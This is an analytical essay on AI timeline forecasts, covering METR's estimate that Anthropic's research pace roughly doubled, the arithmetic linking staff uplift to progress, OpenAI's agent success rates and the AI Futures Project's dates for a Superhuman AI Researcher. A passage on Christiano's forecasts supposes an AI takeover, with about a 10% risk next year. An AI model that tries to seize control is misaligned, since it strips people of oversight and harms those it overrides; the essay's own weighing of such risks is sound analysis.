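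In the invented example of a milestone 40 points away, progress of 14 points a year would reach it in 2.9 years. If the whole field sped up 1.9 times, that would fall to 1.5 years, and a law that takes two years would come six months too late. However, METR measured only one company, so its result may not hold for the whole field.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If the pace has doubled, this implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

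The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One argument is that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. But it also began well before Claude "led" any significant part of Anthropic's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversaw it. Anthropic rated the share that Claude led at below 1% in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI could still have helped as an assistant, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this is mostly how it helps. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI has accounted for more of the acceleration since then.

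METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything not already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether they affected material its conclusions depended on, and they did.

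Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second concern is reasonable if the speed-up is dangerous. But the redactions also leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the two conclusions that matter most to forecasts, that AI is the main cause of the speed-up and that nothing obvious will stop it.

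Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. In a text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team.

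Some evidence supports METR's independence. It takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. It also criticised its host, Anthropic, which had publicly reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic's private figure was 1.97, which made the statement true but not very informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In a later stock-market filing, Anthropic said it had passed the threshold it had set for itself, two years of progress in one.

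Outsiders have partly tested the benchmark finding. Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 rather than 1.9. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility about an early version of Mythos, and suggested that Anthropic might also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic had left visible. Shlegeris is right, but his reply cannot persuade anyone who has not seen the rest of the case.

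The baseline is also in doubt, because Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025 and then caught up with its rivals. Its acceleration does look smaller when measured against theirs. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because money also pays for experiments, data and staff. Still, it makes the 80% harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

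METR also tried other statistical methods, other benchmarks and fewer models, and almost all of these variations still gave a figure of around two. Even on Ord's reading, Anthropic is progressing faster than before. There is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, but it is less certain by how much, and even less certain why.

### Why uplift is not the same as faster progress

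Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than they would without it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated their uplift from the company's best internal model at about 12 on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company's.

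METR has found that workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable. In its 2025 experiment, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results were only very weak evidence of the true speed-up, which METR thinks had grown by then. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. In a separate review, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

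Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one test of a fourfold uplift: whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could work four hours for every hour that passed. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. An uplift of 12 would be like fitting 480 hours of meetings, thinking and coding into a 40-hour week.

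Someone may really write code 12 times as fast and still get much less than 12 times as much done. Suppose coding takes up a share s of a researcher's time, AI makes it k times faster, and every project still needs the same amount of other work. The researcher's overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times faster, the researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before.

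Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) agreed that eight times the code is not eight times the research. But if each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

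A strict bottleneck would have limited the output of code as well as research. If coding was half the job and every piece of code needed its usual share of other work, engineers could at most have doubled their useful output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that they can partly replace other work with code, for example by testing ten ideas rather than thinking hard about which one to test. In one common economic formula, where coding and other work each have a weight of one half, eight times the code with the same other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

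The weak point in Kwa's analysis is its assumption about the value of each line of code. In the comments, a reader said they could test more product ideas in code at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. If many of the extra lines serve ideas nobody would have bothered to try before, the uplift is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and conclusion.

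Speeding up researchers speeds up the company's progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, so that the pace is proportional to the square root of researchers' output. Quadrupling their output would then double the pace, and multiplying their output by 12 would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. If researchers' output counted for only 30%, multiplying it by 12 would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is roughly what METR found. The staff polls and the benchmark results are therefore compatible, but only under assumptions that nobody has tested yet. METR's estimate also does not depend on the staff's figure of 12 being right.

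### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more of its data than Anthropic. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), described AI agents working a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that research overall would probably speed up less than these numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of people's time and become bottlenecks. Computing power might also become a bottleneck.

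OpenAI's sequel, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), estimated that between March and October the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates differed widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

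*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, that means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, an uplift of about 1.7. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company's tools, but this uplift is far below 12. Staff also reported that the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people.

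The same article gives OpenAI's closest equivalent to METR's headline number. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, which seems to directly contradict a doubling at Anthropic.

Most of the contradiction comes from different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past. OpenAI's comparison is with Epoch's estimate for the best models from any company, over an overlapping period. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic had been gaining 9 points a year while the leaders gained 14. Doubling its pace would take it to 18, only slightly faster than OpenAI. A company that was catching up could therefore double its pace while the frontier moved only a little faster. If that is what happened, the 1.9 is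 a poor guide to how much less time the world has. Success rates on research tasks measure how much AI can do at OpenAI, not how fast OpenAI's next models are improving.

Explanations for the speed-up differ between companies. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict held-out text, a measure of progress in the first and largest stage of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that this measure improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation. METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Both explanations could be right, since they concern different companies. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi's *OpenAI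 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that both measures are badly misleading about real work. He finds that agents working inside Google succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and those inside OpenAI only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Using ECI scores to extrapolate METR's graph gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

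A large part of this gap was predictable. METR times contractors who are new to the task, while a researcher who knows the project might do the same work ten times faster. The messiness of real work could explain the remaining factor of three or four. A constant gap would not change forecasts much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate it would delay the forecast milestones by a year and a half.

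Naam's more important claim is therefore that real-world horizons are also growing much more slowly. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks, treating one group as 2.8-hour tasks and the other as 5.7-hour tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
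| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success, not far from METR's 3.6 months, but would take more than 18 months to double at 80%. The doubling times differ because agents got much better at long tasks while the curve became flatter (β fell from about 1.0 to 0.7). The 80% figures are shaky because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to, but they support Naam's observation that reliable performance has improved slowly.

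OpenAI's data may understate the improvement. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents got better. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. A fixed share of hopeless requests would also lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, and Naam's correction for them is uncertain. Neither point shows that benchmarks give the right rate of progress for real work.

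Which horizon matters depends on how easily people can catch a failure. A researcher can run four agents on the same bug and keep whichever fix passes the tests, so an agent that succeeds half the time may be nearly as useful as a reliable one. But when an agent chooses a research direction, a mistake may not show up for months.

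## How forecasters turn measurements into dates

To turn a measurement into a date, a forecaster picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, estimates how fast it is growing, and decides how large it will be when AI reaches the milestone. The AI Futures Project did this with several quantities in its update of 10 November 2026. METR's findings on Anthropic, published five days earlier, were the main reason the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027.

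### From METR's estimate to a 1.7-fold speed-up

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues conclude from these estimates that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Without AI's help, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR estimates that the new pace is between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. If AI's share stays at 80%, that range implies an AI-caused speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.1 times. Toby Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4 times, implies an AI-caused speed-up of 1.3 times.

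If progress rises with the square root of researchers' output, a 1.7-fold speed-up means that their output has almost tripled.

The size of the speed-up surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model rather than the measurement, but they reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with it.

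### The simple extrapolations

In one method, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line until that taste is good enough for a SAR. That happens in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. They get this early date without assuming that AI progress will speed up.

The result also depends on how good AI's taste is today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) mentioned preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. Those tests used problems with checkable answers, and models did much worse at METR's more open-ended task of designing new evaluations.

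Another method uses Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them work. If these estimates keep growing at a constant exponential rate, SAR arrives in mid-2028, the latest date from any of the methods. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than this because AI should speed up its own development, but they also think employees may exaggerate their gains.

Forecasters can also extrapolate Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. An S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 99% around June 2027. Reaching 99% would not by itself mean SAR, because people still oversee the work that Claude leads, and a company with a SAR would not need them to. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the shares at several levels of automation and estimate that SAR will arrive in late 2027.

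They also relate uplift to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Recently, each extra ECI point has raised AI's uplift to software research by a larger factor than the point before. If this factor keeps rising linearly, SAR arrives in December 2027. The date moves up to July 2027 if AI made no real contribution until 12 months ago, because the same growth must then have happened in less time.

In a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, which implies SAR some time in 2027. The model assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Several people who expect later dates doubt that assumption.

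### The full model and the overall forecast

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. This is earlier than the taste extrapolation because AI usually has better research taste at the start of these runs, typically equal to a median researcher's in September 2026, and because automation then keeps raising the pace.

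When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the speed-up was growing even faster in most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November.

The February 2027 date is less certain than it looks. Kokotajlo's August forecast put less than 4% probability on a speed-up of 1.7 or more, so the filter keeps only a small share of the model's runs, those with fast progress. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Someone who trusted both the model and METR's range would also keep many runs with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4, and those would give later dates.

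After weighing all of this, every forecaster expects SAR to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Their methods agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it seems because most of them use data from Anthropic and extend trends that are only about a year old.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group adopted a similar condition in August, after realising that it had never settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention. This condition can change the headline forecast. For example, if SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance that SAR arrives in 2027 is 45%. A reader can accept the forecast and still think that SAR will probably come later.

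### One extrapolation worked through

The uplift method is the easiest to check by hand. In August, Lifland and colleagues used it to predict when the Automated Coder, the milestone before SAR, will arrive. They assume that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so subtracting 1 leaves what AI adds.

If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, the time left is

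T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take it to 16 in 20 months, and it reaches 19 after about 21 months, in May 2028.

The next table shows the date for other doubling times and thresholds, always starting from an uplift of 2 in mid-August 2026.

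| Doubling time | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 8 months | September 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |

All of these inputs are defensible, but the dates span almost two and a half years. The full model gives a threshold of 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 20 because the model ignores the fact that AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

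The starting uplift matters just as much. METR's experiments with software developers suggested an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the central date from May 2028 to May 2029. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and starting from 4 moves the central date to September 2027.

The doubling time came partly from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the April figure reflected Claude Mythos, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, out of respect for colleagues who felt growth was slower. With a two-month doubling time, the formula would have given about May 2027, a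 year earlier than his central estimate.

Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, the error changes the starting point but not the doubling time. The doubling time would be misleading if their exaggeration had grown, perhaps because enthusiasm inside the company rose as the models improved.

The group used to rely on METR's time horizon for this forecast. It now gives uplift more weight because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A third method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and a guess at how much a leading company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. But the three forecasters admit in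 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

### Limits on computing power and money

Most people who expect later dates accept that AI is already speeding up research but doubt that the speed-up will reinforce itself. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a discussion with Kokotajlo that their main disagreement was over a software-only singularity. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of one in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

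Their disagreement is hard to settle because no company has been in the situation they are trying to predict. A company with a SAR would have abundant research talent but relatively little computing power for experiments. Suppose its research talent grows a hundredfold while its stock of chips stays the same. Progress would become ten times as fast under the square-root rule, but would barely speed up if every advance needed a fixed number of large experiments. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that self-improvement in this situation could fizzle out completely or "go vertical", and that he doesn't think anyone knows which.

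The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple version, a loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. If each leads to one only a fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 points brings further gains of 2, 0.4 and so on, for a total of 12.5, so AI would keep adding to progress without causing an explosion.

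Naam wrote in September, before METR's findings, and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But a 1.7-fold speed-up does not settle the question, because some of it could come from running many more copies of Claude on many more chips. A feedback loop that needs a growing supply of chips cannot continue through software improvements alone.

In *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, cites sceptics who noticed that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending is driving the acceleration, progress will slow when investors stop funding further increases.

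Figures from OpenAI suggest how soon cost could matter. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for another year, it would reach about $780,000 a day per researcher. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price, but growth this fast cannot last long.

The timing of any shortage also matters. Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028. That could delay a milestone otherwise expected in the 2030s, but it would be too late to prevent a SAR in 2027. In a Toronto lecture, Christiano accepted that AI cannot keep improving at this pace indefinitely, but saw no evidence that it would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

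### From checkable problems to open-ended ones

AI has improved fastest on problems with checkable answers, so the dates also depend on how much of AI research consists of such problems. Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that most of it does. AI went from struggling with high-school math competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 2026. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

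Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI is now good at this kind of searching and combining, and can do it tirelessly.

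Patel is probably right that AI companies can do without much theory. But checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas a company may have to run a large and expensive experiment to find out whether a training method works at full scale. AI research can therefore be checked in principle, but the checking can be slow and limited by computing power. Christiano similarly concedes in the Toronto lecture that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. He adds that it also attracts far more attention and investment.

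Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of about four. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20-fold increase takes almost 16 months, so a forecaster's date for SAR could move by more than a year depending on which kind of task AI research resembles.

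The same writer thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap is not growing quickly. A constant threefold gap would delay a forecast by less than six months. If the gap is much larger and widening, as Naam argues, the delay would grow every year.

Even Patel does not think today's models could take over ordinary office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that they lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. The early forecasts assume that AI will automate AI research despite such weaknesses, and that the automated researchers will then fix them. Kokotajlo expects the weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated. Someone who thinks AI must learn as people do before it can replace researchers will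 expect both the automation and the fixes to take longer.

### Deferring to the disagreement

Some forecasters choose later dates because other well-informed people do. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that a narrow forecast makes sense only if the forecaster thinks equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Experts on AI come from different fields and notice different things, and nobody can judge all their evidence. Ord therefore thinks mixing the distributions of several experts who disagree is a reasonable approach.

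Mixing different people's forecasts can give a fairly high chance of an early date. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil thinks the chance is about 20%. Someone who gave their forecasts equal weight would put the chance above 35% and still keep Erdil's long tail of later dates.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave a reason not to defer to experts, writing that most did not seem to have thought deeply about the question. That may be true of the thousands of academics who answer surveys, but it is not true of Erdil, who worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI.

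Members of the AI Futures Project also correct for what their model may have missed. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. With such adjustments, three people using the same model had median dates ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

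Deferring to experts has a drawback when they change their minds. Alexander wrote that he mostly followed the AI Futures Project but preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly for what he called "cowardly Outside View reasons". Lifland's median for SAR has since moved from about 2030 to 2027, so anyone who followed Alexander's rule today would get a much earlier date.

### What individual forecasters expect

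The following table lists the forecasts with the milestone that each one refers to.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 1 in 3 by November 2027, if nobody slows down |
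| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ajeya Cotra | An AI population that could survive and grow without humans | Plausible within 5 to 10 years |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | About 20% within 5 years, median 2038 |
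| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Part of the apparent gap of more than a decade between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts comes from their different milestones. Full automation could come long after AI that outdoes every human expert. Their probabilities for the earlier milestone differ by a factor of two or three, which both said was not a huge difference. Erdil also made some testable predictions for next year, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

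Christiano's numbers also refer to different events. The one-in-three figure he gave Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) is for superintelligence. He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The second number is lower because a superintelligent system might not try to take over, or might try and fail. Christiano thinks the eventual chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

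Christiano and Ord disagree about the early years. Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, whereas Christiano gives superintelligence a higher chance of arriving within one year. Some of the difference may be because Ord and Alexander published their forecasts before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Ord has since argued that those findings overstate the acceleration, so Ord's dates may have moved less than other people's.

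Even with the findings available to him, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He writes on thezvi that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also thinks the METR report should not have changed anyone's forecast by much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

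Cotra's range is neither a median nor a probability. After METR's report, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but did not attach a new date to that claim.

Arvind Narayanan gives no date. In a July keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that AI will keep changing society gradually unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. His position therefore depends on whether the event that the other forecasters are trying to date occurs.

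### Panels and crowds

Larger groups might cancel out individual biases, if they understand the question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts which of three scenarios would best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and cuts years of research to days or weeks. The experts' average figures were 28% for the slow scenario, 23% for the rapid one and about half for a moderate scenario in between. The public's average for the rapid scenario was slightly higher, at 26%.

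The Institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, but a critic objected that the question had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, the average answer would be 25%, even though they were all sure that most of the panel would choose something else. One of the panel's own forecasters had misread the question as asking for the chances of each scenario. An Institute employee agreed to make clear that the figures referred only to the best-matching scenario.

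The critic also complained that the slow scenario was not slow. It included AI that could do much of the work of a software engineer or research assistant, and the survey had no option for anyone who expected less. A defender of the survey replied that the experts could give lower forecasts in other questions, and that they would have put more than 28% on "slow" if the scenarios had seemed too ambitious. The critic answered that a high figure could equally have been taken as proof that the wording did no harm. The critic's answer is fair, because only a second survey with different wording could show how much the wording mattered. But the slow scenario looks less ambitious after 2026, because it had AI only rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

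In a smaller study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They also said how certain test results would change their estimates. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median estimate would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would hardly change their estimates, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

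The study's participants said in advance what would change their minds, which few forecasters do. Nobody has yet published a result like the month-long one. METR's latest tests show AI completing tasks of about a week, mostly ones that a computer can score. The pace at one company has doubled, which is also less than the threefold rise participants were asked about, though it happened within 15 months of the study.

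Crowd forecasts vary with the question too. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an average of forecasts from two sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Yet in June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that total US employment would be up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035.

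The forecasts are compatible if firms take many years to adopt AI, or if people whose jobs disappear find new ones. A median can also fail to reflect a serious risk. If the crowd saw a one-in-three chance that AI would eliminate most jobs by 2035, and expected little change otherwise, its median forecast could still be a fall of only a few per cent.

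## How far the forecast dates have moved, and what that shows

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. The project was already well known for naming that year, but it had moved its dates later during 2025 before moving them earlier during 2026. Forecasters may change their dates because they are guessing or because they are responding carefully to new evidence, and the reasons for each change help to show which.

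### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company and becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the group began drafting in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

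Eli Lifland and his co-authors still thought 2027 was close to the most likely single year, which comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals of the scenario's AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

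A story written this way tends to have events happen too soon. Suppose it has ten steps, each most likely to take two months but taking three on average, because some steps drag on. A writer who picks the most likely length every time gets a story of 20 months, though the ten steps would take 30 on average.

The table shows how the two forecasters' median dates have changed.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
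|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | TED-AI or similar | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI or similar | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his date later in stages during 2025. In February he accepted an argument from Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between good benchmark scores and full automation. In August he largely agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's case for later dates, and by November he thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his date in July after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

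In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model, and the new one put full automation of coding three to five years later. The group says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. It attributes about two years of a five-year delay to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of progress, although new ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much partly automated research would help. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year to the forecast, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the remaining year.

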